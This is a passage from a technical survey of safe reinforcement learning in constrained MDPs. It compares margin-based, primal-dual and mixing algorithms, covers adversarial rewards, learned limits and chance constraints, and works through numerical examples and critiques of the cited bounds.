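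The main term of the regret is H³√(S³AK)/(τ − c⁰), the same as for OptPess-LP, but here it comes mostly from the margin. By the mixing bound, a margin of Δₖ can reduce the reward by ΔₖH/(τ − c⁰) in each episode. Estimation errors contribute only about H²√(S³AK). A margin that shrank faster than 1/√k would lose less reward but would no longer cancel the errors.

### The episodes before the margin fits

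While the margin exceeds the slack, the tightened program has no solution, but backward induction still returns a policy for any Lagrange multiplier on the cost. In the CMDP with 50 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and a slack of 1, the formula puts the multiplier above 220,000 by the second episode, although the optimal multiplier for the true limit is at most 20. The learner therefore almost ignores rewards and looks for the policy with the lowest optimistic cost. In this phase, it violates the limit mainly because it doesn't yet know the costs, and it gives up a lot of reward.

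In the proof, the phase lasts until the margin is at most half the slack, which takes about 430 trillion episodes in this CMDP. The bound on the total violation allows every episode up to that point to have the highest possible cost. So the constant in the theorem is large, even though it doesn't depend on K.

### Safe in total, not in every episode

The bounded total is a soft violation, and its difference from hard violation matters even after the early phase. Backward induction returns a deterministic policy, so in the original two-route example the learner can approach the optimal reward only by switching between the routes. Its hard violation then keeps growing by about 0.1 per episode, like that of the alternating learner described earlier. Liu and colleagues' remark that the algorithm violates constraints during the initial episodes applies only to the running total.

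The learner must also know a value for the slack τ − c⁰, which sets the scale η. If the value is too low, the violation bound still holds, but the regret can increase. If it is too high, the weight on the constraint adjusts more slowly, so Q can grow larger than the proof allows and the margins may no longer cancel it.

### Policy-gradient methods with a fixed margin

With many states, even the table of estimates becomes too large. Policy-gradient methods avoid the table by adjusting a policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, in the direction that increases the Lagrangian score. *Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs with Provable Fast Global Convergence* (2021) uses the margin in a policy-gradient algorithm called PMD-PD-Zero. The algorithm lowers the limit by a fixed amount smaller than the slack and is designed to achieve zero cumulative violation.

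In *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Ying, Guo and colleagues (2022) explain why a fixed margin is enough when the number of iterations T is known in advance. Without a margin, their method keeps the average violation below a constant times T^(−1/3). With a margin of that size, the average cost can exceed the lowered limit by the same amount and still be within the real one. The margin reduces the reward by an amount of the same order, so the average gap to the optimal reward is still of order T^(−1/3). Both rates improve to T^(−1/2) if the objective is strongly concave in the occupancy measure.

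This margin covers a different error from the one that the margin in OptPess-PrimalDual covers. The theorem assumes exact gradients, so the margin compensates for the error that remains before the optimisation method converges. Ying and colleagues leave open how many samples the method needs when the gradients are estimated.

Their experiment doesn't test the margin either, because they ran the version without one. An agent moves across a square, divided into 200 × 200 cells, towards a target. Two routes earn a high reward, and an unsafe region in the middle carries a penalty, which is part of the reward rather than a constraint. The policy is a neural network with two layers of 64 neurons, and they estimate its gradients from sampled runs. The constraint requires the policy's occupancy measure to be within a distance of 0.2 of a demonstrated path. The learned policy took the high-reward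 route closer to the demonstration.

The zero violation in these results is again an average over iterations. Ying and colleagues explain that a primal-dual method often can't improve its policy at every iteration because the Lagrange multiplier keeps changing. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) tests two methods meant to make the individual policies converge. In a randomly generated CMDP with a discount factor of 0.9, the researchers raised the required utility from 0 to 0.1. After a finite number of iterations, every policy met the original requirement. This is stronger than a safe average, but the experiment used only one margin, and policies from earlier iterations could still be unsafe.

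Another option is to learn the values of actions directly, without a model. Triple-Q, an algorithm that does this, achieves zero violation without a simulator, according to *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2023). The number of samples it needs grows like 1/ε⁵, where ε is the permitted reward loss. Halving ε therefore requires 32 times as much data, compared with 4 times for methods whose sample count grows like 1/ε².

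### Tightened limits for long-run averages

In a process that never restarts, the learner can also make up for early violations later, because only the long-run average matters. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai, 2024) presents an algorithm that combines a shrinking margin with an optimistic program over occupancy measures. It is called C-UCRL, like Zheng and Ratliff's algorithm, but it needs no safe baseline. The learner knows the rewards and costs and must learn only the transition probabilities.

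The algorithm divides the run into epochs. At the start of an epoch at time t, it sets the margin to a constant times √(ln t / t) and chooses a policy and a plausible model. It follows the policy until it has visited some state-action pair as many times during the epoch as in all earlier epochs combined. Then it updates the estimates and solves the program again.

Aggarwal and colleagues state that their method achieves regret of order √T over T steps with zero violation. They measure violation by the total cost at the end of the run, so later steps can offset early violations. They also assume an ergodic process, in which every policy eventually visits all states and the starting state stops mattering. The learner doesn't have to know the slack, but the slack must exceed a threshold that falls as T grows. With 50 states, 4 actions and an average of at most 100 steps to get from any state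 to any other, a slack of 0.1 meets this condition only in runs of more than about 260 billion steps.

The theory behind this approach is in some doubt. The chapter follows two 2022 papers by Agarwal and colleagues. Chen and colleagues wrote that two 2021 papers by Agarwal and colleagues appear to be wrong, because their proofs don't properly control the bias span in the estimated model. The bias span measures how much the starting state affects the total reward or cost, and it can be much larger in the estimated model than in the true one. The objection may also apply to the 2022 results, depending on how their proofs control the span.

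Chen and colleagues avoid the problem with a primal-dual method that updates its policy in small steps. The method uses a fixed margin, which is based on the planned length of the run and is at most half the slack. If the run is long enough, the accumulated margin cancels all the other terms and the total violation is zero. Otherwise, the length of the run is below a constant, so the total violation is also bounded by a constant. Like OptPess-PrimalDual, the method needs a value for the slack but not a safe policy. It also needs values for how quickly the starting state stops affecting the process and how rarely the process may visit a state.

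### Estimating first and acting safely afterwards

The learner that took each unmarked route 220 times was unsafe only during its tests. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to CMDPs with several rewards and several cost limits. Its algorithm, CSTRL-US, only requires that some policy stays strictly below every limit and that the number of episodes is large enough. Neither a safe policy nor the slack has to be known beforehand.

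During the first phase, the learner ignores rewards and looks for a safe policy:

1. One algorithm chooses policies that minimise a weighted sum of the costs.
2. A second algorithm shifts the weights towards the limits with the least observed slack.
3. The learner adds up the observed slack for each limit and stops when the smallest total passes a threshold proportional to √t after t episodes, apart from logarithms.

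Let ζ be the largest slack that a policy can keep below all limits. The smallest total grows like ζt minus a learning error of order √t, so it eventually exceeds the threshold. The learner then uses an equal mixture of all the policies it has tried as its baseline. Some may have been unsafe, but the mixture is safe because its cost is their average. The learner also computes a cautious estimate of the slack, which is at least ζ/2 with high probability.

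In the second phase, the learner mixes each promising new policy with this baseline, much as S-OPS does. With high probability, every policy in this phase is safe, so the hard violation over the whole run is at most H times the length of the first phase, regardless of the total number of episodes.

The first phase takes about (H⁴S²A + nH²)/ζ² episodes for n limits, leaving out constants and logarithms. In the CMDP with 50 states, one limit and a slack of 1, this is 1.6 billion episodes. The corresponding formula for the early phase of OptPess-PrimalDual, H⁴S³A/(τ − c⁰)², gives 80 billion, and after that phase the algorithm's guarantee covers only the running total.

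The stronger safety guarantee comes with a weaker regret bound. With a single reward, the second-phase regret bound is of order H⁵√(S³AT)/ζ² for CSTRL-US and H³√(S³AK)/(τ − c⁰) for OptPess-PrimalDual. In the example, the CSTRL-US bound is 400 times as large for the same number of episodes. Both are upper bounds, so the actual difference in regret may be much smaller.

### Linear programs compared with primal-dual updates

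| | OptPess-LP | OptPess-PrimalDual | CSTRL-US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | A safe policy and its cost | A value for the slack | None, but some policy must have slack |
| Early episodes | All safe | May be unsafe | May be unsafe |
| Later episodes | All safe | Safe in total | All safe |
| Main computation | Linear program | Backward induction | Convex programs |

Primal-dual updates need less computation per episode. For 50 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, backward induction takes about 200,000 multiplications, while OptPess-LP solves a program with 4,000 variables and 1,000 equations. This advantage is smaller if the learner solves the program only when its data have changed substantially. With the epoch rule of Aggarwal and colleagues, a learner with 50 states and 4 actions solves it fewer than 3,000 times in a million steps. The difference matters most when the program is too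 large to solve. The grid in the experiment of Ying and colleagues has 40,000 cells and 5 actions, so the occupancy measure alone has 200,000 entries, and a finer grid or a third dimension would quickly make the program too large.

A linear program returns a single randomised policy that meets the limit. Primal-dual methods based on backward induction produce deterministic policies, and often only their average is safe. The learner can return an equal mixture of them at the end, but this doesn't help the people affected by earlier unsafe episodes.

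Averaging can also go wrong when a primal-dual method works with occupancy measures instead of policies. Bai and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers to enforce both the flow equations and the cost limit, so their average solution satisfies the flow equations only approximately. The policy computed from it can then have a different occupancy measure and a higher cost, which their margin must also cover. A linear-program solver enforces the flow equations directly, up to rounding errors.

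A safe baseline is needed because every episode must be safe, not because the method uses a linear program. Aggarwal and colleagues' version of C-UCRL optimises over occupancy measures without a baseline because it has to be safe only in total. For long-run averages, linear programs also work under weaker assumptions. Chen and colleagues could not extend their primal-dual method to processes in which some policies never reach certain states. For these processes, they divide the run into blocks and solve a linear program for each, raising the limit instead of lowering it. Both the regret and the violation then grow like T^(2/3).

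## What if rewards change, limits are unknown, or rare bad runs matter?

The algorithms so far assume that average rewards don't change, that the limit is set in advance, and that only average cost matters. If one of these assumptions fails, the margin has to cover something else or move to another part of the method.

### Rewards that change from one episode to the next

Suppose the pay for each route varies unpredictably from day to day, while the hazard rates stay fixed. To cover the worst case, theorists let an adversary choose the rewards of every episode. Regret is then how much less the learner earns than the single safe policy that would have earned the most over all K episodes.

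A linear program based on average past rewards can do badly when rewards change. Suppose the slow route always earns 0.5, while the fast route earns 0.4 in the first episode and then alternates between 1 and 0. Suppose also that a learner knows the hazard rate and always follows the safe policy with the best average reward so far. It takes the slow route whenever the fast route earns 1, and takes the fast route half the time when that route earns 0. The learner earns 0.375 on average, compared with 0.5 for always taking the slow route, so its regret grows by 0.125 per episode.

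The remedy is to change the policy in small steps. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, combine this idea with random costs whose averages stay fixed. They work with losses, which here are 1 minus the reward. After each episode, the learner does the following:

1. Divide each observed loss by the probability of visiting that state-action pair, and set the estimates for all other pairs to zero. If the policy visits a pair in a tenth of its runs and the loss there is 0.3, the estimate is 3 in those runs and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.3. The actual formula uses the highest plausible visit probability plus a small constant, so it slightly underestimates losses.
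2. Multiply each entry of the current occupancy measure by exp(−η × estimated loss), where η is a small step size.
3. Project the result onto the estimated set of safe occupancy measures.

The third step is needed because the numbers from the second step usually violate the flow equations and may exceed the limit. The projection replaces them with the closest occupancy measure that some policy could have under plausible transition probabilities and whose optimistic cost is at most τ. With closeness measured by relative entropy, the projection is a convex program with linear constraints. On the good event, the estimated set contains every truly safe policy, so the projection has a solution and never rules out the best policy in hindsight.

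For example, suppose the learner takes the fast route with probability 0.45, the losses are 0 for the fast route and 0.5 for the slow one, and η is 0.5. If we consider only the junction, the second step raises the probability to 0.512. With a known hazard rate of 0.4, the projection lowers it to 0.5. If the lowest plausible rate is 0.317, the estimated set allows any probability up to 0.631, so the learner keeps 0.512 and its true expected cost is 0.205.

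SV-OPS follows these policies directly, so it sometimes exceeds the limit. Its regret and hard violation are both of order √K.

### Zero violation by mixing

S-OPS, the mixing algorithm described earlier, updates its policies in the same way. It then uses the upper bound w on the new policy's cost to decide how often to follow that policy instead of the safe baseline. With several limits, it uses the smallest of the probabilities they allow. While a tightened linear program reduces the set of policies the learner may choose, S-OPS chooses from a set that is too large and reduces how often it follows its choice.

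Mixing loses reward whenever the learner follows a poor baseline. If λ now stands for the probability of following the baseline, the mixing rule gives

λ·(τ − c⁰) = (1 − λ)·(w − τ).

The baseline episodes therefore reduce expected reward by at most H·(1 − λ)·(w − τ)/(τ − c⁰) per episode. Stradi and colleagues bounded the excesses w − τ without the weight 1 − λ. The learner gathers data on its new policy in only a share 1 − λ of episodes, which can be as small as (τ − c⁰)/H. Their bound therefore had the baseline's slack, τ − c⁰, in the denominator twice, and was of order √K/(τ − c⁰)² for a slack below 1.

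Zuo and Stradi keep the weight in the sum. An episode in which the learner is unlikely to try the new policy provides little data, but it also adds little to the weighted sum. This improves the bound for the same algorithm to √K/(τ − c⁰). With a slack of 0.01 and a million episodes, the main term falls from 10 million to 100,000, ignoring other factors.

Their own algorithm, MA-OPS, first looks for a safer baseline. In each round, it finds the policy with the largest slack under the most favourable plausible model. That slack is an upper bound on ζ, the largest slack any policy has. The algorithm then computes the same policy's slack under the least favourable plausible model. The search ends when this pessimistic slack, or the slack of the original baseline, is at least half the upper bound.

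With a baseline slack of 0.01 and a ζ of 0.2, and again ignoring the other factors, the formulas give a search of 500 episodes, about 25 of which run candidate policies while the rest run the original baseline. The lower bound explains why the search can't be much shorter. Suppose one of two unfamiliar actions is very safe and the other is too costly, but the learner doesn't know which. To be safe either way, it can take these actions in only about (τ − c⁰)/ζ of its runs, or 5 per cent here. Each try provides information of order ζ², so telling the actions apart takes about 1/((τ − c⁰)ζ) episodes. In each of those episodes, the learner loses a constant amount by relying on its baseline.

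If no safe policy is known, Stradi and colleagues use CV-OPS, which first searches for one and then runs S-OPS. The total hard violation doesn't grow with K, but the bound on the search length is of order 1/ζ⁴. For a slack ζ of 0.2, that factor is 625, compared with 25 for the 1/ζ² factor in the CSTRL-US bound.

These guarantees don't extend to costs that an adversary chooses. A policy that was safe in every past episode may be unsafe in the next, so no margin calculated from past costs can rule out violations. Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, allow both losses and costs to change arbitrarily. Their algorithm achieves regret and hard violation of order √K, even if no policy has slack. However, the learner sees the complete loss and cost functions after each episode, and regret is measured only against policies that meet the limit in every episode.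 Yu, Wei and Lee cite a 2009 result by Mannor and colleagues showing that if the comparison also includes policies that meet the limit only on average, no algorithm can keep both regret and violation growing more slowly than K.

### Learning the limit itself

A learner may have to estimate the limit itself. Zuo and He (2025) give two examples in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*. A vehicle in a foreign country may lack information about the local safety rules, and doctors testing a new drug don't yet know the highest safe dose. In their model, each visit to a state-action pair reveals a reward, a utility and a noisy reading of the required utility. They require utility to be at least a threshold, so their "pessimistic" threshold is a higher one, which is equivalent to a lower limit on costs.

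Suppose the learner in the two-route example is given the hazard rate but must estimate the limit, which is actually 0.2. After 1,000 readings between 0 and 1, its estimate is 0.22, with an error bound of 0.043.

| Limit used | Value | Probability of fast route | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.220 | 0.550 | 0.220 |
| Pessimistic | 0.177 | 0.443 | 0.177 |
| Optimistic | 0.263 | 0.658 | 0.263 |

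The pessimistic limit makes the policy safe for the same reason as before, but the margin now covers the error in the estimated limit. If the hazard rate is also estimated, the learner needs a second margin to cover the error in that estimate.

SPOT, Zuo and He's primal-dual algorithm, doesn't include the second margin. It always adds a bonus to the estimated utilities, so it underestimates costs, and the user chooses only whether the threshold is pessimistic or optimistic. With either threshold, regret and soft violation are both of order √K. Because the bound covers only soft violation, even the pessimistic version may often be unsafe.

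Zuo and He conclude that pessimistic thresholds reduce violations but increase regret. Their theorems support the claim about regret better than the claim about violations. The pessimistic regret bound multiplies a term containing the price by √(SA/g), where g is the share of past episodes that the learner uses to estimate the threshold. For 50 states, 4 actions and a share of one half, this factor is 20. But with one constraint, the two violation bounds scale in the same way with the numbers of states, actions, steps and episodes.

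The pessimistic theorem also assumes that some policy satisfies the pessimistic threshold with room to spare, and the algorithm needs a bound on the resulting price. The error bound for the threshold after N visits to a pair is

min{ H, √( 4H²·ln(mSAHK/δ) / N ) },

where m is the number of constraints. For the CMDP with 50 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and a million episodes, it equals H until a pair has about 100 visits, and it takes about 40,000 visits to fall to 1. While it equals H, the pessimistic threshold is at least the highest utility any policy can achieve, so the assumption can't hold in the first episodes.

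SPOT is also meant for limits that change over time, so it averages only the most recent share of episodes. Suppose the limit is 0.2 for 10,000 episodes and then drops to 0.1. If the learner gets one reading per episode and averages the most recent half, its estimate at episode 15,000 is about 0.133, compared with 0.167 if it used all episodes. The estimate is still 0.033 too high, about twice the 0.016 margin that Hoeffding's inequality gives for 7,500 readings. The theorem about the estimate assumes a fixed average threshold, so it doesn't cover the error caused by outdated readings.

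### How an average can hide rare bad runs

The hazard in the two-route example has a cost of 1, but a run in a 20-step process can have a total cost of up to 20. Very different policies can then have the same expected cost.

| Cost of a run | Expected cost | Runs that cost more than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 every time | 0.2 | None |
| 1 in one run out of 5, otherwise 0 | 0.2 | None |
| 2 in one run out of 10, otherwise 0 | 0.2 | 10% |
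| 20 in one run out of 100, otherwise 0 | 0.2 | 1% |

All four policies meet an expected-cost limit of 0.2. A chance constraint separates them by limiting the share of runs whose total cost exceeds a budget B:

P(total cost > B) ≤ α,

where α is called the risk level. With B = 1 and α = 0.05, the third policy fails. The fourth passes, although its worst runs cost ten times as much, because a chance constraint doesn't consider how far a run exceeds the budget. If a cost of 20 is unacceptable even once in 100 runs, the user needs a lower risk level or a second constraint with a higher budget.

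An expected-cost limit can enforce a chance constraint. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative cost exceeds B is at most its expected value divided by B. Limiting the expected cost to αB therefore keeps this probability at or below α, but is often much too strict. With B = 1 and α = 0.05, the limit is 0.05, which excludes a policy with a cost of 0.2 in every run, even though that policy never exceeds B.

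### A recursion for the risk

The probability of exceeding a budget isn't a sum of separate contributions from state-action pairs, because the effect of a further cost depends on how much the run has already cost. Lu and Yi deal with this by adding the remaining budget to the state. For a given policy, let v(s, b, h) be the probability of eventually exceeding the budget from state s at step h with b left. Then

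v(s, b, h) = Σ p(s′ | s,a)·v(s′, b − cost, h + 1),

where the sum runs over next states. At the end, v is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise.

The method rounds the initial budget down and every cost up, which keeps the number of budget values finite. Because the process is discounted and never ends, the method also stops the calculation after enough steps and sets aside part of the budget for later costs. Any run that exceeds the real budget therefore also fails the rounded test. But a policy whose runs all cost exactly the real budget, B, is safe and still fails the rounded test every time.

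If the transition probabilities are known and policies may randomise, the rounded problem is again a linear program over occupancy measures, because failing the test is an event at the final step. But the program can be very large. One of Lu and Yi's test problems has 10 states and 2 actions, so the ordinary discounted program would have 20 variables. Including 1,281 budget values and 217 steps increases this to about 5.6 million.

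Lu and Yi's guarantee for estimated models covers only deterministic policies, for which the problem is NP-hard even if every transition is known and certain. They prove this by turning the knapsack problem into a process that visits the items one by one. Packing an item earns its value and uses up its weight from the budget, which equals the knapsack's capacity. Their sample bound therefore assumes that a planner can solve the optimisation problem. In one experiment they checked all 256 policies.

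### The certificate and the tightened problem

The learner draws n next states for each state-action pair from a simulator and builds a confidence set around the observed frequencies. It then computes the recursion backwards, at each step using the probabilities in the set that make failure most likely. The result is the policy's certificate, an upper bound on its true risk. The confidence sets allow for next states that never appeared in the data, and their size depends on a known maximum number of possible next states.

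Errors accumulate slowly in this calculation. If κ is the largest relative entropy that a confidence set allows between the observed frequencies and a candidate distribution, the relative entropy between whole runs of H steps is at most Hκ. Pinsker's inequality converts this into an error of at most

e = √( Hκ/2 )

in the probability of any event, including exceeding the budget. Applying the inequality at each step and adding the results would give H·√(κ/2), which is larger by a factor of √H. The certificate is never below the true rounded risk and at most 2e above it.

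The tightened problem maximises estimated reward over policies whose certificate is at most α − 3ρ/4, where ρ is a margin the user chooses. With enough data to make e at most ρ/8, every certificate is within ρ/4 of the true rounded risk, so a policy with a rounded risk of at most α − ρ has a certificate of at most α − 3ρ/4. If such a policy exists, the tightened problem has a solution, and the solution is safe because its true risk is at most its certificate. If the problem has no solution, the algorithm returns no policy.

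The lower risk level isn't necessary for safety. The certificate already includes a margin for estimation error, so a certificate of at most α would be enough, as Lu and Yi state in their proposition. Subtracting 3ρ/4 only excludes more policies that are already certified as safe.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, and for a fixed maximum number of next states, the method needs

SA·( 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) )

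samples in total. The first term is for estimating rewards and the second for certifying the risk. A matching lower bound shows that neither is avoidable in the worst case. With 50 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and an ε of 0.5, the first term is 800 million. The second is 200 million for a ρ of 0.01 and 20 billion for a ρ of 0.001.

This sample count isn't directly comparable with the one for strict feasibility under expected costs, which looks larger because it contains 1/(1 − γ)⁵. The two results use different benchmarks. For expected costs, ε includes the reward lost to the margin. Lu and Yi compare their policy only with policies whose rounded risk is at least ρ below α, so their ε leaves out the reward lost by excluding all other policies.

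That loss can be large when policies must be deterministic. Suppose one policy earns 1 with a risk of exactly 0.01, another earns 0.5 with no risk, and α is 0.01. Any positive margin then halves the reward. If the learner could choose between them at random before each run, the risk would be the weighted average of the two policies' risks, and a margin of 0.001 would reduce the reward by only 0.05.

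### Experiments with chance constraints

In the test problem with 10 states, the learner chooses between a safe and a risky action in each of eight decision states. Entering a bad state incurs a cost of 1, with a discount factor of 0.95 per step. The budget is 0.5, α is 0.13 and ρ is 0.0035, so the certificate can be at most 0.127375. Lu and Yi repeated the experiment 150 times for each sample size.

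| Samples per state-action pair | Trials that returned a policy |
|---|---|
| 500 or 1,000 | 0 of 150 |
| 2,000 | 30 of 150 |
| 5,000 or more | 150 of 150 |

Every policy the algorithm returned was safe. By comparison, ensuring that e is at most ρ/8 would require about 31 billion samples per pair. The proof needs this condition to guarantee that a solution exists, but safety requires only valid confidence sets, so a user can start with far fewer samples and collect more if the algorithm returns nothing.

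With 8 million samples per pair, the average reward was 4.400, close to the optimum of 4.404. A learner that enforced the chance constraint through an expected-cost limit of αB earned 3.908, about 11 per cent less than the optimum. In a simulated power network with a battery, the rewards of the best policies for the two constraints differed by only 0.2 per cent. The reward lost by using Markov's inequality thus depends heavily on the problem.

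Lu and Yi also test a policy-gradient method that needs no model. It trains with a risk level lowered by 2ρ and then checks one candidate policy on fresh runs, accepting it if its observed risk plus ρ/2 is at most α. In the same test problem, training took 168 million runs and the check another 602,267. The candidate's observed risk was 0.1262, or 0.1279 with the margin, so it passed. Its reward was 4.295. Training is only proven to approximately reach a point where small changes no longer help, which may be far from the best policy.

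### What all these guarantees take for granted

All the theorems in this section assume fixed transition probabilities, including those that let rewards or costs change arbitrarily. If ice raises the hazard probability in the two-route example from 0.4 to 0.5, a policy that takes the fast route with probability 0.496 has an expected cost of 0.248. Mixing with a baseline doesn't help if the ice makes the baseline unsafe too.

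The guarantees also apply only to the cost function as written. In the test problem with the bad state, entering that state after 13 steps incurs a cost of 0.95¹³, or 0.513, which exceeds the budget of 0.5, but entering it one step later incurs only 0.488. A policy that always entered the bad state after 14 steps would therefore satisfy the chance constraint with a measured risk of zero.
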